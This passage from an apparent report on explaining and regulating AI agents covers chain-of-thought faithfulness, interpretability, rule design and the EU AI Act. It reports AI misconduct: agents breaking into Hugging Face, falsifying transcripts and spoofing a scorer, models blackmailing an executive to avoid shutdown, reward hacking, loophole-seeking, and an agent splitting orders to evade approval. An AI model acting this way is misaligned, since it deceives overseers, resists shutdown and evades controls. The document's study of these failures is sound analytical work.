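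That conclusion is probably right, but this comparison was almost certain to produce it. SHAP received only six yes-or-no labels for each run, with no information about individual steps, so it could not identify a particular step. It also explained the simple model, not the agent. The better argument for traces is that they preserve the order of events. An engineer can use a trace to see that the agent lost track of a booking at step 12, though the trace may not show why.

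### Whether an agent can explain itself

Asking an agent about an earlier decision is the easiest way to get an explanation, but the model answers by generating new text, generally from the log and whatever else is in its input. It can give a plausible reason without any access to the computation that produced the decision.

In 2025, Anthropic's researchers compared Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 with its internal workings. Inside the model, one pathway estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit, and the two combined to give the correct answer, 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, its explanation was the method children learn at school, in which you add 6 and 9 and carry the one, which did not match how it had computed the sum.

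The chain of thought, which a model writes before it acts, seems more promising because it can influence the action. Another 2025 study, Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested whether it includes what influenced the model. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39 per cent. Developers have since replaced both models, so these rates are out of date, but they show that a long and sensible chain of thought can leave out what decided the answer.

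Fazl Barez and colleagues argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2025) that a model's written chain of thought is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding the model. A model processes many things in parallel, but its chain of thought presents one sequence of steps. The model may also write down a wrong intermediate result and still reach the right answer without correcting the mistake, which suggests that it didn't use the written step. Barez and colleagues want researchers to test a chain of thought before relying on it as an explanation.

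The integrator could do this by replacing the claim in the agent's reasoning that nobody would be affected with a statement that somebody lives next door, then letting the agent continue from there many times. If the agent turned off the heating just as often, the original claim probably didn't lead to the shut-off. If it did so much less often, the claim mattered, although something else may have led the agent to write it.

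The opposing view is that a chain of thought can be useful evidence even if it is not a complete explanation. METR (2025) used simple monitoring of this text to find and catalogue reward hacking in its own tests. The text indicated that the models cheated even though they knew users did not want them to, which a record of their actions alone might not have shown.

In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Scott Emmons and colleagues explain when to expect a model's written reasoning to show how it reached a decision. A model can follow a simple hint, such as an answer suggested by a professor, without writing anything down, so its text may be only a rationalisation. But it needs the text to work out a complicated plan. When the researchers made the bad behaviour hard enough to require written reasoning, the models revealed it in that reasoning.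 Models could learn to hide their intentions only with considerable help, such as detailed strategies written by people.

A chain of thought is therefore likely to be more useful for exposing an elaborate plan to break into a server than for explaining why a job applicant got a low mark. Two words in a summary can lower the mark without any written reasoning about them. The applicant, who has a legal right to an explanation, is in a situation closer to the case of the professor's hint.

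A company can also learn more from what the text contains than from what it leaves out. If an agent writes that it will split an order to avoid approval and then does so, the company has good evidence of the reason, but if the agent writes nothing about approval, the company can conclude very little from the omission.

Even this evidence may become weaker. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that the reasoning of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, had become less monitorable, meaning that it is harder to tell from the text what the model is doing. Developers can also damage the evidence by penalising a model for writing about cheating, because the model may learn to cheat without writing about it, as happened in a 2025 OpenAI experiment. Yet OpenAI's plan after the Hugging Face attack included more monitoring of chains of thought, which is reasonable as long as it isn't the only safeguard.

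### Looking inside the model

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study a model's internal computation to avoid relying on the model's own explanations. One tool, the sparse autoencoder, breaks the model's internal activity into parts that people can often recognise, such as a pattern that appears when the text concerns cold weather. Researchers can then trace how these patterns influence one another, and strengthen or suppress one to see whether the output changes. This kind of intervention is better evidence of what caused an output than a correlation or the model's own explanation.

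In the heating case, this could help settle whether the agent made a mistake or took a shortcut. If a pattern for frozen pipes was active when the agent turned off the heating, the model had probably represented the danger, and giving it better information about frost might not help. If the pattern was absent, the agent may have failed to connect turning off the heating with frozen pipes. Either finding would need testing, because a pattern can be active without affecting the decision.

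An agent's decisions are hard to explain because each run involves so much computation. When Anthropic's researchers traced the addition problem and similar examples in 2025, their method gave a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Understanding one result could take a person several hours, even for a prompt of a few dozen words, and an agent may process millions of words. Chaduvula and colleagues also point out that these methods explain one step of a model's operation at a time, so they don't show how an error moves through memory, tools and later steps.

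It therefore makes sense to use the trace to find the decisive steps and study the model's internals only at those steps. But studying the internals requires access to the model's parameters, which developers of the leading commercial models keep secret. The property company and the integrator would have to rely on the developer, which might be a defendant in the same case.

### What investigators could learn about the Hugging Face attack

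Few investigators of an agent's behaviour have had better records than those who studied the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators, two METR employees and a Redwood Research researcher, spent six days at OpenAI. They received 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board, most of them fragments of files, and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' original chains of thought. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word).

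The records were much less complete at first. OpenAI provided about 80 transcripts and then about 200 more, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When OpenAI later traced a sample of messages about the attack, it could match only about a quarter to an agent in that set. It then invited the investigators back and supplied a larger set, which it chose with a simple search for agents that had used the board.

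The additional transcripts changed the investigators' understanding. They learned, for example, that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage in one of the agents' projects, was the name of an agent that coordinated hundreds of others. They also discovered that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. A court that received only the transcripts a company had selected could easily have accepted the earlier account.

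METR tested whether the larger set was complete by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the agents that wrote them. It found the exact action behind 93 messages and the likely author of another six, and failed to trace one. Individual actions had no timestamps, so the investigators estimated when each occurred from moments when an agent had seen the time. In a test against known times, half of these estimates were within about 12 seconds, though the worst was around nine hours off.

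Three people could not read all this in six days, so they used agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol to search the transcripts, classify what they found and select passages for a human to check. This took roughly $400,000 worth of computing, which is more than anyone would spend to explain a €2,400 flood, and OpenAI provided it for free.

The same AI analysts classified the motives of the 100 agents mentioned earlier. Besides interest in the scorer and in solutions, they labelled 66 agents as wanting shared infrastructure or login details, 44 as exploring opportunistically and 21 as wanting to help other agents. A list of motives can make such behaviour look more deliberate than it was. METR reports that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them and simply hoped to find something useful.

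These labels rely on the agents' own reasoning, so they could miss an influence that the agents never wrote down. The analysts were also unreliable. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to accept the point of view of the agent they were reading about. When an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-sounding description, the analyst did not make clear that this was deceptive.

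GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack, making up about 5 per cent of the agents involved. METR noticed no lies in the model's analysis but couldn't rule them out. Using another company's model for some of the work would have reduced the risk of lies, though not the ordinary errors.

The transcripts were not entirely reliable either. The agents had developed ways to deceive the scorer by making it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. At least 96 transcripts contained false results. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but more skilful falsification would have been harder to find. This is a serious problem for any diagnosis based on traces, because the diagnosis depends on the trace recording what happened.

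The chains of thought may have been more trustworthy in this respect. The investigators searched for agents that planned to alter their written reasoning to deceive the scorer. They found none, and they don't know why. One possible reason is that OpenAI tries not to train its models on their chains of thought, so the models may have learned to treat them as text no scorer would check. If so, the practice protected evidence that investigators later needed.

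METR doesn't know why many of the agents on the board, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. Its agreement with OpenAI limited the investigation to seven questions and a fixed period, and allowed the company to remove confidential information from the report. METR says these redactions did not affect its conclusions, except where noted in the report. It acknowledges that the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced some drafting and editing decisions.

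According to The Decoder, METR wants investigations of serious incidents to establish what motivated the agents and how training and deployment produced those motives. This investigation made progress on the agents' motives, but their origin in training was outside its scope. The investigators also couldn't change the instructions or the scoring and run the main model again, which could have been the best test of what caused the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model afterward, making another attack by it less likely, and told the investigators that its own researchers couldn't use it either.

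## Why rules written in advance miss what agents do

Even a good investigation comes after the harm. To prevent harm, a company usually writes rules for its agent and checks that the agent follows them. The property company did this, and its agent followed all three rules but still split a €570 repair into smaller orders and let a pipe freeze.

The case against relying on such rules has five premises:

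1. The author of a rule can list only conduct that they foresaw.
2. An agent picks its means while it is running, after somebody has written the rules.
3. The possible means are too many to list.
4. An agent that pursues a score may satisfy a rule's words and defeat its purpose.
5. Checks of single steps miss harm that lies in the sequence.

If these claims are true, an agent that complies with the rules may still be unsafe, and the company may still be using it unlawfully.

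### What the author of a rule can foresee

Legal theorists discussed the limits of foresight long before AI agents existed. In the chapter *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* of *The Concept of Law* (1961), H. L. A. Hart imagines a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers cars, buses and motorcycles, but may or may not cover a child's electric toy car. Hart calls this uncertainty "open texture". General words have clear cases, but in unclear ones somebody has to choose whether they apply.

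Hart gives two reasons why no legislator can avoid this. One is ignorance of fact, because nobody knows every combination of circumstances the future will bring. The other is what he calls indeterminacy of aim. Whoever wrote the park rule had decided that quiet mattered more than letting people drive through, but not whether it mattered more than children's fun. Asking what the legislator wanted would not settle the case of toy cars, because the legislator had not yet formed an aim about them.

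In 1958 Hart debated this rule with Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, calls their exchange a landmark of modern jurisprudence. Fuller imagined that citizens wanted to mount a working military truck on a pedestal as a war memorial. The truck is plainly a vehicle, yet hardly anyone would want the rule to exclude it. Fuller concluded that a rule's language alone can never determine a legal outcome. That seems too strong, since a park keeper can turn away a delivery van without thinking about the rule's purpose.

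Fuller's example is still closer to the heating case than Hart's is. The rule's wording is unclear about the toy car, but it clearly covers the truck, and that result seems wrong. A €190 order is clearly below €200, so more precise wording would not have helped the property company.

Recent law also shows that drafters write rules for the situations they can picture. The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, was written for content that one user provides and another requests. Platforms now offer AI tools that generate posts from a user's prompt. Reed and colleagues cite an argument that the user and the platform produce such a post jointly, which would put the post outside the Act. They also describe an investigation of the platform X by Ofcom, the British regulator. Ofcom could examine whether X had dealt with the risk that users would see illegal AI-generated images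 there, but not how the separate Grok service created them.

These examples support only a limited form of the premise. The author of a rule can't decide in advance how to treat a situation they never thought of, but the rule can still apply to it. For example, a law against killing covers killing someone with a poison that chemists discovered after the law passed.

### Counting the ways to do a task

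An agent's steps can vary from run to run and still stay within foreseeable limits, just as a die roll is unpredictable but can't be a seven. Osmond and Jego argue that an agent's intermediate steps are inherently unforeseeable because the agent generates them as it runs and may do something different next time, but this doesn't follow. They rely on such a limit themselves when they criticise the UK's data protection regulator for worrying that an agent's purposes might be too wide. They argue that an agent can use only the tools it has, so if it reads personal data it doesn't need, a developer failed to restrict its access.

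The range of possible actions can still be enormous. Suppose the heating agent has twelve tools and takes ten steps, using one tool at each. The number of possible sequences is

12¹⁰ = 61,917,364,224,

or about 62 billion. Checking one sequence per second would take almost 2,000 years. The real number is much larger, because the agent also chooses the details of each step, such as the price of an order. On the other hand, many of the sequences are absurd, such as writing to the same tenant ten times. Either way, nobody could approve or forbid them one by one.

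A rule can ban a whole class of actions, so its author does not have to imagine any of the sequences it excludes. If the company takes away the heating controls, that one rule excludes 36 billion sequences, 58 per cent of the total, and leaves 11¹⁰, or about 26 billion.

Hart argues that legislators can ban killing without settling unforeseen cases in ways they would later want to change. People kill one another in very different circumstances, but the killing almost always matters more than anything else about the situation. The exceptions, such as self-defence, are few and fairly easy to describe.

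Unlike killing, turning off the heating is the right thing to do in some ordinary situations, such as when a radiator is leaking or an engineer is working on the boiler. Breaking into a stranger's server and deleting the only copy of a company's accounts are much closer to killing in this respect, and a ban on either would work well for almost any agent.

The checker also has to recognise the class of actions the rule covers. Software can easily block a tool, but an agent without heating controls could pay an engineer €60 to turn off the boiler. A ban on letting pipes freeze would cover every method, but software can't tell from a booking whether a pipe will freeze. As the class gets broader, the rule catches more methods but becomes harder to check in advance, until it is in effect an outcome duty.

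The company could instead list what the agent may do and block everything else. If the agent had only three tools, for reading requests, writing to tenants and booking an approved plumber, it could take ten steps in 3¹⁰ = 59,049 different sequences. A computer simulating one sequence per second would finish in under 17 hours. This approach works well when the company can't foresee every danger, because the software blocks any tool that nobody thought to permit. But the agent couldn't call a locksmith for a tenant locked out at night, and it could still use its permitted tools to close a noise complaint by telling the tenant that the noise was normal.

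### Keeping to the words and defeating the purpose

An agent that aims only to satisfy the letter of the law may choose a course of action that fits the law's wording but undermines its purpose. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) calls this the "nearest unblocked strategy". *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models would find such strategies without being asked.

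The researchers built 72 simulated settings. For 32 of them, they took real regulations and other institutional rules and removed the amendments that had closed known loopholes. Another 20 were new settings with planted loopholes, and the last 20 moved these into invented worlds.

In each round, the model Qwen3-30B-A3B read the rules and the scoring system and wrote several plans. A second model, Gemini 3 Flash, identified the actions in each plan, simulated the results and calculated a score. Training then made high-scoring plans more likely. When a plan exploited a loophole, the system patched the rules before the next round.

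One setting gave a traveller a point for every dollar saved on a flight and fifty points for arriving. The trained model suggested "hidden city" tickets, cheaper tickets to a more distant city on which the traveller gets off at the connection. It advised taking only hand luggage, since a checked bag would go on to the final city, and not linking a frequent-flyer account to the booking. This one plan matched nine of the ten amendments the researchers had removed.

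Across the 32 historical settings, the trained model's strategies matched 61 per cent of the removed amendments. Four other models trained the same way matched 46 to 52 per cent.

The model may have remembered some of these loopholes, because people have written a lot about hidden-city tickets. Training also added less than the main result suggests. When the researchers gave the untrained model the same number of attempts in a single batch, it matched 54 per cent of the amendments. In the invented worlds, where memory should help less, the untrained model found 61 per cent of the planted loopholes and the trained model found 52 per cent. The study is therefore stronger evidence that models produce loophole strategies when asked for a high score than that training causes this behaviour, and the first finding is enough to support the premise.

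The safeguards that Liu and colleagues tried had little effect. When they multiplied the penalties in the scoring system by 20, the model took longer to find its first loophole but still found most of them. The model often refused when asked directly to find loopholes, but almost never when asked to maximise a score. When it reviewed its own strategies, it recognised only 37 per cent as exploitative.

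These results come from a simulation in which models wrote plans but did not carry them out. The study also relied on Gemini 3 Flash to judge whether a strategy matched an amendment, although the model agreed with human reviewers on 93 of 100 examples. Liu and colleagues present the results as evidence of a mechanism, not as a measure of real economic damage.

A company might respond by explicitly forbidding the harmful act. Anthropic tested this in its 2025 experiments on "agentic misalignment", which gave models from several developers access to a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the agent learned that an executive intended to shut it down and that he was having an affair. Many models threatened to reveal the affair. Explicit instructions not to do such things made blackmail less common but did not eliminate it. Hernandez Delgado adds that the agents often concealed steps in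 their reasoning.

The experiments do not show how often current agents would do this at work, because the scenario left the agent few other ways to protect its goal and developers have since replaced the models tested. Results from newer models are mixed. A strict instruction nearly stopped GPT-5 from cheating on the easier set of impossible programming tasks, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face ignored the limits in their instructions.

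Checking for broken rules can catch an agent's disobedience but not its use of loopholes. A competent check of the agent's messages should find a blackmail email, but the same kind of check would pass the three €190 orders because they break no rule.

### Patching the heating rules

The property company could try to fix its rules after the flood. The table lists some patches for the spending limit and the missing heating rule. Each spending patch requires human approval for a total above €200.

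| Patch | What the agent could still do | Useful work it delays or blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Add up all orders for the same repair | Record one leak as a bathroom repair and a ceiling repair | An €80 return visit after a €150 repair fails |
| Add up all orders for the same flat within 30 days | Leave the last part of the repair until day 31 | A €95 tap in the same month as a €120 lock |
| Add up all orders for the building within 30 days | Spend the first €200 on something unnecessary | Almost every later repair that month |
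| Never turn off the heating in an empty flat in winter | Set the thermostat to 2°C | Stopping a leak from a radiator |
| Keep every flat at 8°C or above | Leave a cold pipe in an outside wall, far from the sensor | Stopping a leak from a radiator |
| Keep every flat at 8°C or above, except in an emergency | Record the noise as a dangerous boiler fault | Little, if the agent recognises emergencies |

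The minimum temperature works much better than the spending patches. It would probably have saved the pipe, whatever the agent's reason for turning off the heating. It works better partly because a sensor measures the temperature, whereas the agent itself writes the descriptions that determine whether two orders belong to the same repair. Temperature is also closely connected to the harm, while the size of an order is only a rough sign that a manager would want to see it.

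The exception for emergencies brings back Hart's problem, because somebody has to decide what counts as an emergency. If the agent decides, the company has replaced part of its rule with a standard and let the agent judge whether its own actions qualify for the exception.

The harm a broad rule does depends on whether it makes the agent ask first or forbids the action. Suppose the 30-day rule for each flat sends the manager 60 orders a year, of which four are parts of a split repair. At €3 each, she spends €180 worth of time to catch the four she wanted to see. If the rule banned those orders instead, it would block 56 harmless ones. A broad rule that makes the agent ask is therefore safer than a broad ban, as long as the manager doesn't get so many questions that she stops reading them.

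None of these patches changes the agent's goal. If the agent can no longer turn off the heating, it might respond to a complaint about a flickering light by turning off the light. Liu and colleagues saw something similar when they continued training for 100 rounds in five settings. The airline setting accumulated 65 loopholes and 54 patches. Many patches banned the visible form of a strategy but left its mechanism intact, so later plans did much the same thing in more compliant language.

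The patches were of some use. In most of the five settings, the highest score came early, and by the last round the pass rate was zero in four of the five. Those zero pass rates could mean that the patches had finally closed the loopholes, or that they had forbidden nearly everything. A language model wrote the patches, and an experienced regulator might have written better ones.

Human regulators have had the same difficulty, though. A brand-name drug company in the US could delay a cheaper competitor several times, for 30 months each, until Congress limited it to one such delay in 2003. Some companies also paid competitors to stay out of the market, and in 2013 the Supreme Court made those deals subject to competition law. Another tactic is to move patients to a slightly different product, and bills to stop this have not passed. The trained model found these loopholes in the same order,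 which suggests that an agent can find in one training run what took companies decades. Liu and colleagues see this as a way for governments to look for loopholes before a rule takes effect.

### Harm that lies in the sequence

A check applied to each order separately can't detect that three orders pay for one repair. A company can instead keep a running total, as the spending patches do.

Lawmakers dealt with a similar trick long ago. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and federal law makes it a crime to split a deposit to avoid the report. The crime depends on the person's purpose, so a shopkeeper who deposits $6,000 on two consecutive days because that is what she earned has done nothing wrong. Purpose is harder to establish with an agent, since it is possible that no human intended to avoid approval and that the agent wrote nothing about avoiding it.

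Sequences are harder to check when the steps are of different kinds. Suppose the agent mutes a leak alarm so that a plumber can work without setting it off. When the plumber later reports that the job is done, the agent turns the water back on. Each action is sensible on its own, but the alarm is still muted, so it won't sound if the repair fails.

A rule could prohibit running the water while the alarm is muted. A computer can easily check all 780 pairs of steps in a forty-step run, and all 9,880 combinations of three. But somebody first has to say which combinations are dangerous, and that requires the same foresight as writing any other rule.

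Sometimes harm comes from the combined actions of several agents. Reed and colleagues warn that financial firms may use agents with similar models and overlapping training data. These agents could all adopt the same strategy without any agreement between the firms, causing sudden market movements. Each firm could check its agent's entire trace and find nothing wrong.

This premise has less experimental evidence than the one about loopholes. Liu and colleagues say that monitoring outcomes matters most for agents because actions that are each permissible may be harmful when combined in a plan, but they did not test agents that carry out such plans.

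### When rules are worth their cost

Companies rely much less on human judgement than they would if catching every possible harm were their only concern, because judgement is expensive. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) explains that rules usually cost more to create, because somebody has to work out their content beforehand, while standards cost more to interpret and apply.

Suppose a rule costs the property company €3,000 to research and program, and nothing to apply. Under a standard, the manager judges each case herself, which costs €3 of her time per decision. The rule is cheaper if it covers more than 1,000 decisions.

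An agent makes many decisions, which favours rules, but it can also create many new kinds of situation, which favours standards. Suppose it makes 40,000 decisions a year, and judging them all would cost €120,000.

| Kinds of decision | Decisions of each kind | Cost of writing a rule for every kind | Cost of judging every decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4,000 | €30,000 | €120,000 |
| 1,000 | 40 | €3,000,000 | €120,000 |

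Most businesses are somewhere in between, with a few common kinds of decision and many rare ones. It makes sense to write rules for the common kinds and use judgement for the rest. Hart thought legal systems generally make a similar compromise between rules that people can safely apply to themselves and questions that officials settle later.

Rules are also more predictable. A landlord who must keep flats at 8°C knows what to do, but one who must take reasonable care may learn what that required only from a court. Kaplow argues that people are more likely to follow the law when they can work out cheaply how it applies to them. An AI agent can process thousands of pages of rules cheaply, so detailed rules may be more practical for agents than for people.

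Some of the problems in the patching exercise arise because the rules are short, not because they were written in advance. Kaplow separates how detailed a law is from when its content is decided. The company could write a heating rule that accounts for the weather, the position of the pipes and any leaks. This rule would block less of the useful work, but it would take more effort to write.

Rules are also harder to argue with. Under a standard, a company can claim that a precaution would have been too expensive, and outsiders may be unable to check its costs. An agent can find excuses too, as some did in the Hugging Face attack, but a payment system with a €200 limit blocks any larger payment, whatever the excuse.

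The strongest argument for rules is that software can enforce some of them regardless of what the agent tries to do. Reed and colleagues think policies for reviewing an agent's decisions are not enough, and a company must also use technical means to keep the agent within its expected scope. Technical limits are a good answer to the experiments in which agents ignored explicit prohibitions.

But such enforcement fails when the software does, as OpenAI discovered when its agents reached the internet. It also doesn't close loopholes such as the split orders.

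### Which part of the argument survives

Rules written in advance can still limit what agents do. A company can ban a class of actions without listing every action in it, remove tools from an agent, and set limits that a sensor or payment system enforces. To prevent a specific harm, such as a frozen pipe, a well-chosen rule may be almost all the company needs.

The narrower conclusion, that compliance doesn't prove an agent safe, still holds because it requires only that some harmful conduct passes the checks, whether through a loophole or a combination of individually harmless steps. The large number of possible sequences makes this more likely, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it.

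Complying with the three rules would prove that the property company acted lawfully only if the law required nothing else. The company also owes the neighbour reasonable care, and a court can find that it failed to take that care even though its agent passed every check.

A passed check is still evidence, and its strength depends on how many harmful runs it would have caught. Suppose 5 per cent of an agent's runs are harmful, and 99 per cent of the harmless ones pass. If 90 per cent of the harmful runs also pass, the probability that a run which passed is harmful is

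(0.05 × 0.90) / (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.99) ≈ 4.6 per cent,

so the manager has learned almost nothing. If only 10 per cent of the harmful runs pass, the probability falls to about 0.5 per cent, and the check is worth having.

These rates can change when the company replaces its staff with an agent, or one agent with another. Perhaps only one in ten caretakers who wanted to avoid approval would have thought to split an order. If a new agent routinely splits orders, the same spending limit catches far fewer of the repairs the manager wanted to see.

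## How the EU AI Act and sector regulation apply to agents

Public regulation adds to the three rules the property company wrote. The EU AI Act's requirements depend on how it classifies a system. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an online overview of the law, describes four levels of risk. The Act bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and sets detailed requirements for high-risk systems. It sets only transparency requirements for some other systems, and hardly any requirements for most.

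### Classification by intended purpose

A system can be high-risk if it is a regulated product, such as a lift, or a safety component of one, and EU law requires an outside body to assess that product. It can also be high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, which includes recruitment, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. Classification depends on the system's intended purpose, meaning the use the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, a system can be high-risk even if a human is involved.

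An agent's classification under the EU AI Act depends much more on its use than on how it is built. Nannini and colleagues point out that most agents share the same basic design, a language model that calls tools. An agent that screens CVs is high-risk, while one that summarises meetings is subject only to transparency duties, even if both run on the same model.

Many agents have no single purpose, and an integrator may sell one as an assistant for any office task. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a provider that presents a system as broadly useful is taken to intend high-risk uses too, unless it consistently excludes them. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising shows the agent doing it, for example sorting CVs. The draft is not binding, but its approach is sensible, because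 it makes a company that benefits from a vague description accept the legal consequences. Nannini and colleagues say such a company can either block the high-risk uses both by contract and technically, or build the product to meet the strictest requirements it can foresee.

A deployer can also change an agent's classification with a one-sentence instruction in its settings. If the property company told its repair agent to sort job applications, the company would legally become the provider of a high-risk system and take on the duties of a software company that sells one, even if it were only a small landlord.

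The classification depends on a description that somebody wrote before the agent started work, so the method works least well when the agent itself makes the change. Suppose the heating agent detects that one caretaker closes requests slowly and stops giving him work. Annex III covers systems intended to allocate work according to people's individual behaviour, but nobody intended this agent to do that. The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, but that mainly concerns what people do with a system. Here nobody has misused the agent, which has found another way to close requests faster.

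### Classifying the heating agent

The closest category in Annex III is safety components in heating supply. The European Commission justifies this category on the grounds that a failure could endanger lives and cause disruption. Its example from digital infrastructure is a system that controls fire alarms in cloud computing centres. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* calls the category a "narrow gateway" because a system must meet several conditions all at once, including that its provider intends it as a safety component.

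The heating agent's purpose is to handle repair requests in rented flats. It is probably not high-risk, even though it can burst a pipe, because it is intended neither to protect people nor to run a heating network. An agent that keeps the pressure in a city's heating network within safe limits would be much closer to the high-risk category.

The property company's recruitment agent, which screens applicants for a caretaker's job, is clearly high-risk. The table compares the duties that would come with each agent once all the relevant parts of the Act apply.

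| Duty | Heating agent | Recruitment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people they are dealing with AI | Yes, when it writes to tenants | Yes, if it communicates with applicants |
| Manage risks and assess the system before sale | No | Yes, the integrator |
| Design the system for human oversight (Article 14) | No | Yes, the integrator |
| Supervise, monitor and suspend use if necessary (Article 26) | No | Yes, the property company |
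| Document the underlying model | Yes, the developer | Yes, the developer |
| Comply with the GDPR | Yes | Yes |

On Nannini and colleagues' reading, no EU law requires anyone to check before sale that an agent like the heating agent won't freeze a pipe. They argue that the EU's general product safety law probably doesn't cover software that isn't part of a physical consumer product. The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, can require protection against attackers, but not that an agent avoid harming people when it operates normally. The neighbour can only claim damages afterwards, including under the Product Liability Directive.

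### The dates after the Omnibus

The EU changed the AI Act's timetable with the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists the new dates, and the Commission's draft guidelines list the original dates for high-risk systems.

| Duties | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Bans on most prohibited practices | 2 February 2025 |
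| Duties of developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with Commission fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| Transparency | 2 August 2026, but older generative systems had until 2 December 2026 to mark their output |
| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) |

The Commission had wanted the start dates for the high-risk duties to depend on when technical standards and similar tools became available. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead, so the duties will apply even if the standards are late. Legal 500 warns companies not to count on another extension.

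Nannini and colleagues found that by early 2026 the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically about agents, and that the Commission's help desk called its own thinking on them "only preliminary". The AI Office had, however, confirmed that the bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people are particularly relevant to agents. It had also said that a model's autonomy and use of tools can count towards classifying it as a systemic risk, which brings extra duties for its developer. The general principles in the Commission's May 2026 draft on high-risk systems discuss general-purpose systems but do not mention agents.

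In November 2026 the Commission published final guidelines on the transparency duties. Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026) reports that, under the guidelines, a deployer is whoever is responsible for the decision to use a system and for how it is used, which "does not necessarily require technical control". A business that hires an advertising agency is not a deployer if it doesn't decide whether the agency uses AI. By the same reasoning, the property company is the heating agent's deployer even though it can't inspect the model. It might not be a deployer if it had hired a repair firm that chose to use an agent.

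### Assessment and documents before sale

Before selling the recruitment agent, the integrator will have to assess whether the agent meets the Act's requirements. Providers make this assessment themselves for most uses in Annex III, including recruitment. They have to identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them to an acceptable level, test the system and document the results.

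It can be unclear whether to assess an agent as one system or several. Nannini and colleagues describe an agent that delegates finding information, writing code and drafting emails to three other agents. Together they could count as one system or four, depending on whether the provider also sells the three separately. If they count as four, each high-risk system needs its own assessment, and these separate assessments may not cover harm caused by the systems' interaction.

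Tests before sale are also less informative about an agent than about a fixed scoring formula. The integrator could run 1,000 sample applications and find no unfair rejections, but a customer may then connect the agent to a database that wasn't part of the tests. Nannini and colleagues consider existing evaluation methods too immature to show reliably that a group of agents will stay within the range of behaviour that was assessed.

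The integrator also depends on documents from the developer of the underlying model, which are necessarily general. Reed and colleagues note that a developer has to document known biases in its training data but probably can't predict how the risks differ between a bank in Frankfurt and one in London. The integrator must still consider risks that the developer's documents omit. It may also take on the developer's duties if it retrains the model heavily. The Commission's non-binding threshold for heavy retraining is one-third of the computing power used for the original training.

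### Human oversight and the deployer's duties

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, monitor it, and intervene or stop it. Oversight has to match the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. This is a standard in the legal sense, because the Act doesn't list the steps a person must approve.

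An overseer could not approve every step an AI agent takes. If a recruitment agent takes forty steps for each of 300 applicants, checking all 12,000 at five seconds each would take almost 17 hours. Nannini and colleagues recommend choosing which steps to check by the risk of each action. For irreversible actions whose risk would otherwise be unacceptable, they consider a later review insufficient and want a person to be able to intervene before the action takes effect. The recruitment agent could then summarise references by itself but would need approval to send a rejection.

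They also argue that written instructions cannot guarantee oversight, because a model may have learned to evade supervision, either from examples in its training text or because evasion earned rewards during reinforcement learning. The limits should therefore be outside the model. For example, an agent that summarises emails should have software access that lets it read them but not delete or send any. This reading turns a broadly worded duty into a fairly specific engineering requirement, but it doesn't prevent harmful actions within the permitted access, such as misreading a reference that the agent is allowed only to read.

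Oversight may also protect the company more than the applicant. Nannini and colleagues cite Melanie Fink's warning that the human overseer can become a "liability sponge", blamed for failures they could not realistically have prevented.

Under Article 26, the property company, as deployer, must use the recruitment agent according to its instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, check the quality of the data the company controls, monitor the agent and keep its logs. The company must suspend use if it has reason to think the agent may present a risk. Reed and colleagues classify most of these as duties of care and treat the duty to suspend as absolute, but a court would still have to judge what gave the company reason to suspect a risk.

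A duty to follow the instructions works well when the manual describes what the machine does. An agent's manual can describe its tools and limits, but not every way the agent may combine those tools. The property company could follow the manual exactly and still end up with an agent that treats "limited availability" as grounds for rejection. Monitoring is therefore more important than following the instructions, but it is the duty a small landlord is least equipped to perform.

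### When a changing agent needs a new assessment

A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change after sale that the original assessment didn't foresee and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The concept comes from EU product law, where a change is usually a single event, such as installing new software, but an agent can change gradually without any new installation.

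Nannini and colleagues divide such changes into three groups. If an agent chooses among documented tools or looks up new documents, and the provider tested and documented this behaviour, it is not a modification. If the agent's model continues to learn from use in ways the provider didn't assess, it may be a modification. The hardest group is emergent drift, in which an agent discovers new ways to combine its tools or accumulates memories that gradually alter what it does.

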